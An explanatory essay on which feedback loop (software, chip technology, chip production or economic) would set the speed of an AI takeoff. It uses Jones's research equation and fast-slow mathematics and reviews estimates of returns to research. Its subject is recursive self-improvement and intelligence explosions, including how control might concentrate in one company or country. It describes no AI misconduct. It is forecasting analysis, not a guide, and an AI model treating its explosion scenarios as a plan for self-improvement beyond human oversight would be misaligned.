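# Which feedback loop sets the speed of AI takeoff: fast software progress and slow hardware growth

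## The feedback loops in AI progress and how long each takes

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from a careers charity, sorts the people who have thought most about takeoff into two camps. One camp expects steady progress followed by an explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while the other expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

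Feedback loops explain much of that gap. AI helps people make better AI, which then helps more. But the various ways to improve AI take very different amounts of time. A team can change a training algorithm in days and train a new model with it in a few months. Better chips take longer to arrive in quantity, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Governments may therefore have only months to react if software sets the pace of a takeoff, but years if factories do.

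According to the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published on 30 November 2026, AI agents at the leading companies already write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### Good's argument

The idea that this process could run away dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines.

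Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on repetition. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion, because each round might bring a smaller improvement than the last until progress stalls. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's "unquestionably" on these grounds. They say the explosion could fail to arrive because good ideas may become harder to find, or because some other input, such as computing power or human judgement, may hold the process back.

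Good's argument also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. It covers designing machines, but a new design has to be trained or manufactured before the next round can begin. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. For AI, it depends heavily on which part of the system the new design improves.

### One trip round each loop

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop. Economists add a fourth, financial loop.

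In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods used to build AI, while the hardware stays the same. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a small but complete example. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent in which Gemini, Google's language model, proposes programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones seed the next round of proposals. The agent sped up a large matrix multiplication routine central to Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Optimising such a routine had taken experts weeks, but AlphaEvolve did it with days of automated experiments. This is a feedback loop because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, the model whose training it sped up.

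The drop from 23% to 1% implies that the routine accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so most of the improvement was lost at the next link in the loop. To measure a loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage each link's output rises when its input rises by 1% (economists call this an elasticity). They multiply these elasticities around the whole loop to get the loop gain, which is how large an improvement comes back relative to the one that went in. AlphaEvolve completed its loop quickly, but the loop gain was very small.

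In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design or manufacturing of chips, the new chips deliver more computing power, and that power trains and runs better AI. The best-documented case is again Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that an earlier system, AlphaChip, arranged the components on three generations of TPU, producing in hours layouts that take people weeks or months. AlphaEvolve proposed changes to the circuits themselves. In 2025 it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google adopted the change for a coming TPU after checking that the circuit still gave correct answers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that an AlphaEvolve circuit is in the silicon of the next generation. AlphaChip took weeks out of the layout stage, but neither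 system shortened the time a chip spends in the factory.

The chip production loop increases the number of chips, and nobody has closed it yet. In its full form, robots would mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories, the extra chips would train better AI, and the better AI would design better robots. The loop might start in the car industry. 80,000 Hours notes that car factories make about 90 million cars a year and estimates that, after conversion, they could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. Those robots would build factories, some of which would make chips. The case for a strong gain is that twice as many robots with twice as many tools can build about twice as much, as long as raw materials hold out.

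The economic loop needs no new invention. In 80,000 Hours' example, if a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could do a knowledge worker's job, its owner might earn $20 an hour from it, or even $200, and would spend the proceeds on more chips. A weaker version of this loop is already running. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the leading AI companies have been expanding their computing power three- to fourfold a year while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold.

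Cunningham and colleagues observe that this loop can run at the scale of one firm or of a whole economy, and that the larger economic loops are slower. Within a budget cycle, one firm can spend new revenue on existing chips by outbidding other buyers. The industry as a whole can only get more chips once factories have made them, so the economic loop also includes the time that production takes.

### The lags, the order and three kinds of explosion

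Davidson and colleagues estimate that the main delay in the software loop is about three months, the time it took to train a new leading model in early 2025. Changes made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, take much less time.

In the chip technology loop, a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but the new chips matter little until they rival the existing stock in number. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this takes about a year, using as a proxy Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling roughly every 12 months. A lab could equip its largest training run sooner by devoting a bigger share of the new chips to it. Other improvements in chip technology take longer. For example, when the Dutch company ASML improves the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, the new machines have to be built and installed in factories before any printing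 begins. The chip production loop is slower still, because building a new factory takes years.

The people who proposed dividing AI progress into three feedback loops call the division natural but somewhat arbitrary. Each loop contains faster and slower parts, and one could draw the lines elsewhere. They do not expect a loop to move at the speed of its slowest part, because the slow parts often contribute little to progress and because AI improved through the fast parts can help to shorten the slow ones.

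They also expect AI to take over the loops from fastest to slowest. Software research comes first because it is entirely virtual. AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data they need, and this loop's short lag gives them the strongest incentive to start there. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that do not build AI, the tasks are more varied, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it involves manual work all along the supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

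From this order follow three kinds of intelligence explosion, which Davidson and colleagues use loosely for any very rapid AI progress driven by such loops:

- In a software explosion, better algorithms are enough by themselves, on roughly the chips that already exist.
- In an AI-technology explosion, progress needs AI-driven improvements in chip technology as well as in software, but robots do not have to build new factories.
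- In a full-stack explosion, progress needs all three loops, including the physical production of chips.

A later loop adds to an earlier one. Even if software progress has flattened out by the time AI-designed chips arrive, the new chips make new algorithms possible, and the software loop starts again. Although an extra loop can only add speed, an AI-technology explosion is less sudden than a software explosion because it happens in a world where software alone was not enough and progress could not take off until better chips arrived.

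The three kinds of explosion would also put different companies and countries in control. Whoever owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms could carry out a software explosion alone, most likely in the United States and conceivably within a single company. An AI-technology explosion would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which hold key parts of the semiconductor supply chain. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

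### The research equation

Whether a loop runs away or fizzles out is a quantitative question, and most current models approach it with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability. As a rough measure, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The left-hand side of the equation is the speed at which A rises. L is research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is.

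The argument depends on the two remaining symbols, λ and β. λ is the penalty for working in parallel. Two researchers working at the same time duplicate some effort, so doubling the staff usually less than doubles progress, in which case λ is below 1. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, each percentage gain in A takes more research than the one before, so a team of constant size makes slower and slower proportional progress. β is normally above zero. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

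AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on how much computing power there is and how efficiently the software uses it. Ord writes this as L = C × A, where C is computing power. The product is effective compute: doubling the chips and doubling the efficiency both double the number of AI researchers one can run. Substituting it into the equation gives

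dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A now affects its own growth in two ways, because existing ideas affect the search for new ones and better software means more researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to C^λ A^(λ−β). As A increases with hardware held fixed, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The usual way to express this is the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. It has a practical meaning: r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If r is above 1, a doubling of AI researchers yields software that can run more than twice as many of them, and the next doubling comes sooner. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead. Both versions pass 1 at the same point, where λ equals β.)

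For example, with invented values of 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for β, r is 1.2, and a tenfold rise in A raises the growth rate by about a quarter. If β is instead 0.75, r is 0.8, and the same rise in A cuts the growth rate by nearly 30%.

The substitution L = C × A rests on some assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as a product of three factors: the returns to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. The substitution makes the last two multiply to 1, which is reasonable if AI does all the research and nothing else is in short supply. While people still do part of the research, r above 1 may not be enough for acceleration. Ord objects that the equation models a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays constant, and that researchers who also became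 cleverer might do better than it predicts.

### Three meanings of "governs"

The claim that one loop governs a takeoff could mean that the loop determines the takeoff's acceleration, its pace or its ceiling. The loop that determines one of these may not determine the others.

Whether growth speeds up without any growth in outside inputs depends on the strength of the feedback loops. A strong loop can accelerate progress even if each cycle takes years, and several loops together can cause acceleration when none would alone. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth becomes explosive once the technological and economic loops combined overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, where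 modelled growth becomes infinite, within six years.

The question of pace is which loop sets the speed of progress over the next several months. Over that period, a loop's generation time matters as much as its gain, and a factory that opens in three years contributes nothing. Acceleration is a poor guide to pace, as the invented numbers above illustrate. Suppose r is 1.2 and, with fixed hardware, the first doubling of A takes six months. The second then takes 5.6 months and the tenth a little over three. The doublings keep getting shorter, and A approaches infinity at about seven and a half years, but someone watching for the first year would barely notice the acceleration.

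If r is 0.8, software progress does not accelerate on its own. But if automation suddenly multiplied research labour a hundredfold, the growth rate would jump almost sixteenfold. It would then decline so slowly that A would have to rise a hundred-million-fold before the rate returned to its original level. This calculation ignores physical limits and the computing power that experiments need, so it is not a forecast. It does show that a loop too weak to sustain acceleration could still drive most of the progress in the months that matter most to a government.

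A loop's ceiling is the point where its progress stops. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a quantity to become infinite; something the equation leaves out takes over first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimate how far each loop could raise effective compute before it meets physical limits. They also give each loop's lag and make judgements about acceleration, and the loops rank differently in almost every column.

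| Loop | Main lag (pace) | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room before physical limits (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | About 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 65% | About 6 more |
| Chip production | Years | About 80% | About 5 more, and another 9 by capturing the sun's energy in space |

The chance of acceleration rises to about 75% when software and chip technology improve together, and to about 90% when chip production is included as well. These percentages are the authors' own judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. On these figures, software is the quickest loop and has a great deal of room to improve, but it is also the most likely to lose momentum if it runs alone. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate, though it starts last.

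The loop that sets the speed of takeoff can change partway through. If r is below 1, software growth on a fixed stock of chips slows until it depends on new chips, and from then on it follows hardware growth. A large enough burst of software progress might instead speed up chip design and factory construction, shortening the delays that would otherwise have held it back.

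## How a fast process comes to follow a slow one

An r below 1 means that software growth eventually follows hardware growth, but r alone does not determine how long this takes. If it takes a few months, people can roughly estimate how fast AI is improving by tracking chip factories and power stations. If it takes years, most of a takeoff could happen before then.

Mathematicians have a standard method for linking a fast process to a slow one, and theorems about when it works. Applying this method to the research equation shows that software comes to follow hardware when r is below 1, but that with plausible numbers this takes years, even though the software loop itself is quick.

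### Freezing the slow part

A fast-slow system is a set of linked equations in which some quantities adjust much faster than others. With one quantity of each kind, the standard form is

ε dx/dt = f(x, y)

dy/dt = g(x, y)

Here x is the fast quantity, y is the slow one, and ε (epsilon) is a small positive number, roughly the ratio of the fast timescale to the slow one. Dividing the first equation by ε shows that x changes at a rate of f/ε. If ε is a thousandth, that rate is a thousand times f, so x moves quickly until f is close to zero.

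A fast process can follow a slow one as a thermometer follows the temperature of a slowly warming bath. The thermometer's reading moves towards the temperature of the water. If the thermometer takes ten seconds to adjust and the bath takes an hour to warm up, the reading is always nearly right and trails the water by about ten seconds.

We can simplify such a system by holding y constant and solving f(x, y) = 0 for x. The solution is the value at which x would settle if y never changed. It is called a quasi-steady state, "quasi" because it shifts whenever y does. We then let y change again and assume that x is always at its quasi-steady state. This lets us replace x with a formula in y in the equation for dy/dt, which leaves one equation instead of two.

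On a plot of x against y, the quasi-steady states form a curve called the slow manifold. With more quantities, it can be a surface. A system that starts away from the curve moves quickly towards it and then drifts along it at the pace of the slow quantity. *A Geometric Theory of Cognition for Machine Intelligence* (2025), which uses the same mathematics for habits and deliberation, describes a landscape of steep, narrow valleys in which the system drops quickly into a valley and then slides slowly along the floor.

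### The enzyme example

The best-known example comes from biochemistry, and Segel and Slemrod (1989) work through it in detail in *The Quasi-Steady-State Assumption*. An enzyme binds to a molecule of another chemical, the substrate, to form a complex. The complex either splits back into enzyme and substrate or turns the substrate into a product, and either way the enzyme is free to bind again. Usually there is far more substrate than enzyme, so the amount of complex levels off almost at once, while the substrate runs down slowly.

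Call the concentration of substrate S and the concentration of complex C. If E₀ is the total amount of enzyme, then E₀ − C of it is free, and the two quantities change as follows:

dC/dt = k₁(E₀ − C)S − (k₋₁ + k₂)C

dS/dt = −k₁(E₀ − C)S + k₋₁C

The constant k₁ measures how readily enzyme and substrate bind, k₋₁ how often the complex falls apart unchanged, and k₂ how often it yields product. C is the fast quantity. Freezing S and setting the first line to zero gives

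C = E₀S / (Kₘ + S), where Kₘ = (k₋₁ + k₂)/k₁

Substituting this into the second line leaves a single equation, dS/dt = −k₂E₀S / (Kₘ + S), which is the Michaelis–Menten law from biochemistry.

In an invented example, there is 1 unit of enzyme and 100 units of substrate, with Kₘ = 100, k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 10 per second. The amount of complex settles in about 0.005 seconds, with half the enzyme occupied. The substrate takes about 12 seconds to fall to 50 units, at which point a third of the enzyme is occupied. So the amount of complex is always changing, but it stays very close to the steady value for the current amount of substrate.

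The difficult part is deciding what counts as fast. Segel and Slemrod calculate how long the complex takes to settle and how long the substrate takes to run down, and they require the first time to be much shorter than the second. They also require that the substrate barely change while the complex is settling. This second condition is stricter, and it requires E₀/(Kₘ + S₀) to be small, where S₀ is the starting amount of substrate. Earlier authors had used E₀/S₀. If enzyme and substrate start in equal amounts, that older ratio is 1 and the method seems bound to fail, yet it works well as long as Kₘ is large. By their account, chemists and mathematicians had studied the problem for at least 25 years before anyone found suitably broad conditions. The right measure of speed had to be derived from the equations, and the same is true for AI.

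### When the method works

Early biochemists defended such approximations on biochemical grounds. According to *On the quasi-steady-state approximation in an open Michaelis–Menten reaction mechanism* (2021), Tikhonov and then Fenichel gave them a solid mathematical foundation only decades later. By Tikhonov's theorem, after a brief initial adjustment, the true solution approaches the simplified one as ε shrinks towards zero. Fenichel showed that for small enough ε the full system has its own slow manifold, very near the curve where f is zero, and that this manifold attracts nearby paths.

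Both results require well-separated timescales and a stable resting value for the fast quantity. Stable means that if the slow quantity is frozen, the fast quantity returns to its resting value after a small push. A ball can rest on top of a dome or at the bottom of a bowl, and f is zero in both places, but if the dome or bowl moves slowly, only the ball in the bowl moves with it.

The system must also stay away from any point where the stability disappears. Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, models how a civilisation produces knowledge. Existing knowledge speeds up the creation of more, while scarce resources and the loss of old knowledge slow it down. If the strength of these forces is constant and the braking ones are weak enough, they balance at two rates of production. The higher rate is stable, but the lower one is unstable, and production that starts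 below it falls to zero. Dolgonosov then lets the braking forces strengthen very slowly, which moves the two balance points towards each other until they meet and vanish. In one run, production seems to level off permanently, but over a far longer period it declines and finally drops to zero.

As two balance points approach each other, the fast quantity recovers more and more slowly from a push, so it is no longer fast just before its resting value disappears. Some systems repeatedly build up slowly along one stable branch and then jump suddenly to another. These cycles are called relaxation oscillations.

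These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. *On the quasi-steady-state approximation in an open Michaelis–Menten reaction mechanism* notes that the simplified equation is sometimes accurate even where Fenichel's theory does not apply. If AI fails one of the conditions, software might still follow hardware, but the theorems no longer guarantee it.

### Existing uses of the method

As far as a search of research preprints shows, nobody has applied either theorem to the speed of AI progress.

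The nearest formal use of this idea is in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether heavy reliance on AI could erode human reasoning. The paper treats machine capability, Z, as fast and human reasoning and knowledge as slow. Its equation for the machines is ε dZ/dt = Z(1 − Z/Z_max), so capability rises quickly to a ceiling, Z_max, that depends partly on human abilities. Tikhonov's theorem then allows Z to be replaced with Z_max, leaving only the human variables to study. But the model assumes both the speed of machine progress and the ceiling, and it has not been tested for the case where people and machines change at similar speeds. The paper is therefore no evidence about how fast a takeoff would be.

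Other papers use parts of the idea. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes fast-slow equations to explain why an ability can appear suddenly while a single model is being trained. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, link AI capability to computing power, data, energy and capital, but they test for runaway growth by comparing their equations with simpler ones whose behaviour they know. Dolgonosov does separate fast from slow, but he warns that the separation fails if the slow coefficients start to change as quickly as knowledge production. He thinks rapid AI development could cause this.

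Ord informally takes the first step of the method. He assumes that computing power grows much more slowly than self-reinforcing software efficiency, so he holds computing power constant, which shows how software would change without hardware growth. The second step is to let hardware change again, which makes sense only if software has a resting value to follow.

### Software growth when computing power grows

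What follows is a derivation from the research equation, and the numbers in it are illustrative. Since C now stands for the enzyme complex, let K be computing power. If AI does all the research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is

g_A = δ K^λ A^(λ−β)

Now let K grow at a steady rate g_K. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_K − (β − λ) g_A

The first term on the right is the push from new chips, which run more AI researchers. The second combines two effects of better software: ideas become harder to find, and each chip runs more researchers. If β is larger than λ, so that r is below 1, the first effect wins and the term acts as a brake. The faster A grows, the harder the brake works, so the growth rate settles where push and brake are equal:

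g_A = λ g_K / (β − λ)

For the growth of computing power, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is a continuous rate of ln 3.3, or 1.19. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r = 0.5, and the resting growth rate of software is 0.5 × 1.19 / 0.5 = 1.19. Software therefore also improves 3.3-fold a year, and effective compute, the product of computing power and software, grows about elevenfold a year.

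Economists call such a state a balanced growth path. Cunningham and colleagues show that on this path the returns to research equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the example, algorithmic efficiency (A) grows at 1.19, and research effort (K × A) grows at 1.19 + 1.19 = 2.38. The ratio is 0.5, which matches the example's returns to research.

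The 3.3-fold figure for software is close to some published estimates of recent algorithmic progress. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for leading models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The match means very little, because the calculation uses round numbers for λ and β and assumes that AI does all the research, which was not true when those gains were made.

Software progress can follow hardware growth without matching its speed. The resting rate of software progress is r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power. At r = 0.5 that multiple is 1. At 0.8 it is 4, so if computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, software would improve almost 120-fold a year. At 0.9 it is 9, and software would improve about 46,000-fold a year. Something outside the equation would surely slow software down before it reached that rate, but software progress could be tied to chip growth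 and still be extremely fast. When r is close to 1, a small error in r also changes the predicted rate a great deal.

At r = 1, software progress on fixed hardware would continue at an unchanged rate, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* When hardware is growing, the growth rate of software keeps rising, by a factor of about 1.8 a year if λ is 0.5.

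If r is above 1, the second term changes sign and pushes in the same direction as the first. The resting value is then negative, which is meaningless for a technology that is improving. The only other point of balance is zero growth, which is unstable, like the ball on top of the dome, because any progress leads away from it. So there is no slow manifold, and the second step of the method fails.

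Such values of r are plausible. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, as an illustration, which gives an r of about 1.39. (A λ above 1 is unusual because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress.) If software starts at a rate that would double it every four and a half months, Li and colleagues find that the equation reaches infinity after about 17 months on fixed hardware. Adding 3.3-fold yearly chip growth shortens this to about nine months. They also show that any fixed delay before improvements take effect prevents the model from reaching infinity, though growth can still accelerate. Without such a delay, when r is above 1, slow hardware growth adds to software's acceleration and does not hold it back.

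### Why a short development cycle is not enough

When r is below 1, software has a resting growth rate, and the theorems also require growth to return to it quickly after a disturbance. Near this resting value, the equation implies that any gap between it and the current growth rate closes at the rate λ g_K.

For the reciprocal of g_A, which is proportional to the doubling time of A, the gap closes at exactly the rate λ g_K, however large the push. In the example, λ g_K is 0.5 × 1.19, or about 0.6 a year, so the gap shrinks to 37% of its original size in about 1.7 years and halves every 14 months.

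This result does not depend on the length of the development cycle. If every experiment took half as long, so that each researcher got twice as much done in a year, δ in the research equation would double. But δ is a constant, so it drops out when we take the logarithm and differentiate. A shorter cycle therefore raises the level of software without changing its eventual growth rate or how quickly it approaches that rate.

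In the enzyme example, the complex settles thousands of times faster than the substrate runs down. The two timescales in the research equation are much closer. At 3.3-fold growth a year, computing power takes about ten months to grow by a factor of e, or 2.7. Software takes 1/λ times as long to close its gap by the same factor, which is 20 months when λ is 0.5. Faster chip growth shortens both times equally, so it doesn't make software any faster relative to computing power. Unless λ is well above 1, software is not the fast quantity in the mathematical sense, even if researchers can test an idea in an afternoon. Its growth rate will still settle if chip growth stays steady for long enough, but too slowly to justify ignoring the period before it does.

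That period could contain most of a takeoff. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research labour a hundredfold. With λ at 0.5, this makes software progress ten times as fast. Suppose this new speed is also ten times the resting rate. After six months, progress is still three times the resting rate, after a year twice, and after two years about 1.4 times. A rises about 84-fold during the first year. Assuming that software already followed hardware would give a rise of only 3.3-fold, which is too low by a factor of 25.

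Software also responds slowly when chip growth falls. Suppose chip growth suddenly drops from 3.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year. In the example, software growth would eventually slow to 1.5-fold as well, but slower chip growth also lengthens the return time from 1.7 years to almost five. Software would still be improving at about 2.4-fold a year one year after the drop, and at 1.7-fold after five years. If this equation is right, a government that restricted the supply of new chips would wait years to see most of the effect on software.

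One published model treats software as if it had already settled, which is a quasi-steady-state reduction, though the paper doesn't call it that. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use the same kind of research equation, but with the computing power spent on experiments as the only input. They find that the growth rate of algorithms converges to λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. They ignore the convergence period because, they argue, computing power is growing so quickly that the half-life of the gap is "on the order of months".

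In Whitfill and colleagues' model, better software does not produce more researchers, so it cannot cause runaway growth. The gap still closes at the same rate as before, λ times the growth rate of computing power. If computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, the gap's half-life is 7 months when λ is 1 and 14 months when λ is 0.5, so their description is fair for present conditions. It is less reliable in a compute slowdown, which is the case they set out to forecast. They acknowledge that the half-life would then be "slightly longer". But if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the half-life at λ = 0.5 would be almost three and a half years, and the convergence period would be too long to ignore.

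### A ceiling set by hardware

The picture changes if hardware limits how good software can get. In the research equation, more chips mean more researchers, but a fixed stock of chips never stops progress completely. Suppose instead that each level of computing power allows some maximum efficiency, A_max, and that AI researchers close in on it within months. A simple equation for this has the same shape as the one Jolakoski and colleagues use for machine capability:

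τ dA/dt = A(1 − A/A_max)

Here τ is the time the software loop needs to make a substantial improvement, and A_max rises as computing power grows. If hardware is held fixed, A rises to A_max and stays there. If A falls slightly below A_max, it recovers at the rate 1/τ, which depends on the development cycle and not on chip growth. Software is therefore now the fast quantity, and the line A = A_max is a true slow manifold.

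The shorter software's cycle is relative to hardware's, the more closely software follows the ceiling. If the ceiling rises 3.3-fold a year and τ is three months, A settles about 30% below the ceiling and then grows at the same 3.3-fold rate. If τ is one month, the gap is only 10%. A sudden speed-up in research would close most of the remaining gap, after which software could again grow only as fast as hardware raises the ceiling.

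Some parts of an AI system clearly have ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernel efficiency is at 50%, better programming can at most double it. But they note that other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Whether software as a whole has a ceiling that rises with computing power is a separate empirical question, and some models of algorithmic progress assume such a ceiling.

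Even a real ceiling sets the pace only once software gets near it. Until then, A in this equation grows at the rate 1/τ, so a three-month τ means a 55-fold improvement every year. How long that lasts depends on the compute headroom, the gap between what existing hardware could support and what current software gets out of it. A thousandfold headroom would last about 20 months. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimate that about 13 orders of magnitude remain before physical limits, and that much headroom would last more than seven years.

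## The view that software progress can run away on fixed hardware

When r is above 1, software progress keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate, even if chip growth is slow. Some researchers think r is probably above 1 for AI research, at least at first, and that software could improve by many orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit. On this view, the first AI systems able to do all of AI research could build far more capable successors within months, using only existing chips.

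### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Good argued that a machine able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Such a machine could use its thinking to find better algorithms, which would let it think more or better and improve the algorithms again. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much the machine would gain from each round, since the outcome would depend on it.

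Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, looked for evidence in chess programs, economic growth and human evolution. Hominid brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and each further gain does not seem to have taken natural selection increasingly long. He took this as evidence that the returns to better brains do not fall off steeply. An AI could also use its growing intelligence to redesign itself, which our ancestors could not do. He expected an intelligence explosion but was very unsure how long it would last. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) quotes him as saying it would last "months or years, or days or seconds".

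Evolution is a weak guide here, because natural selection finds improvements very differently from people writing training algorithms. Later researchers in this tradition try to measure the returns to AI research directly.

### A workforce that writes its own successors

Eth and Davidson make the modern case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so by their estimate, the chips that trained a leading model in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years the number would be many millions. The first copies might need a lot of computation to do an expert's work. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would equal only a few thousand experts. But software efficiency was already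 doubling about every six months, so the computation needed would soon fall. They guess that with AI doing the research, efficiency would double every month or two.

They illustrate what happens next with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing papers. At the start, the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

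Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the second doubling, and four researchers need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, the third takes a little over a month, and the software level in the model reaches infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce, which is the same condition as r above 1.

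In a more realistic version, Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that leading AI systems have recently improved 64-fold a year from software and hardware together. So even if software progress slows down, it could bring a year of progress at something like today's pace, starting from systems that can already do all of AI research.

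Proponents of this view accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to how good a program a fixed set of chips can run. But they see no reason for that limit to lie just above the human level. They argue that humans are simply the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the cleverest possible.

### Measuring r in existing software

The quickest way to estimate r from past software progress is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, but the estimate can be far off unless both have grown at steady rates for a long time.

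*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, to show how badly simply dividing growth rates can misestimate r. Stockfish's developers record how much playing strength each new version gains, which can be converted into the extra computing time that would have given the same gain. They also record how many tests they run each day on proposed changes, which serves as a measure of research effort. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the full research equation to about 255 measurements gave 0.83.

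For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, so they started with a very broad range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used that average to narrow it.

| Field | What improved | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | Computing time for a given playing strength | Tests per day | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
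| Computer vision | Computing power to train a model | Authors publishing on the subject | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed to learn a task | Authors publishing on the subject | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Computing time to solve a problem | Authors publishing on the subject | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | Computing time to solve a problem | Authors publishing on the subject | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

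The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals, calculated on the assumption that the research equation is correct. Nobody can check that assumption with only one measurement per field. The high figure for SAT solvers is particularly fragile because its rate of progress comes from a statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, combined with the rule of thumb that hardware doubles every two years.

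Analysts disagree about which estimate in the table to trust most. Epoch AI, which produced the estimates, gives most weight to chess in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* because chess has the best data. That estimate is below 1, which points towards a slowdown, and Epoch calls it weak evidence against a runaway. Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision, where the estimate is above 1 and points towards an acceleration. They consider it more relevant because it uses deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, whereas the version of the chess engine Stockfish in the data mostly did not. Neither estimate rules out a value on the other side of 1, since even the chess estimate is only a little more than one standard error below it.

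### From chess and vision to AI researchers

The runaway argument depends on how many more AI researchers a given chip can run after each improvement. The computer vision estimate instead measures the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures data. Eth and Davidson think training compute is a fair proxy for the compute needed to run a model. They cite OpenAI's finding that in image recognition, the compute needed to run a model halved every 15 months and the compute needed to train one halved every 16.

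All these estimates also come from years when researchers' computing power was growing. More computing power lets them run more experiments and try methods that only work at a larger scale. If some of the progress was due to hardware, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, which suggests that they depend on each other. It concludes that the data are consistent with a software-only runaway but are not strong evidence for one.

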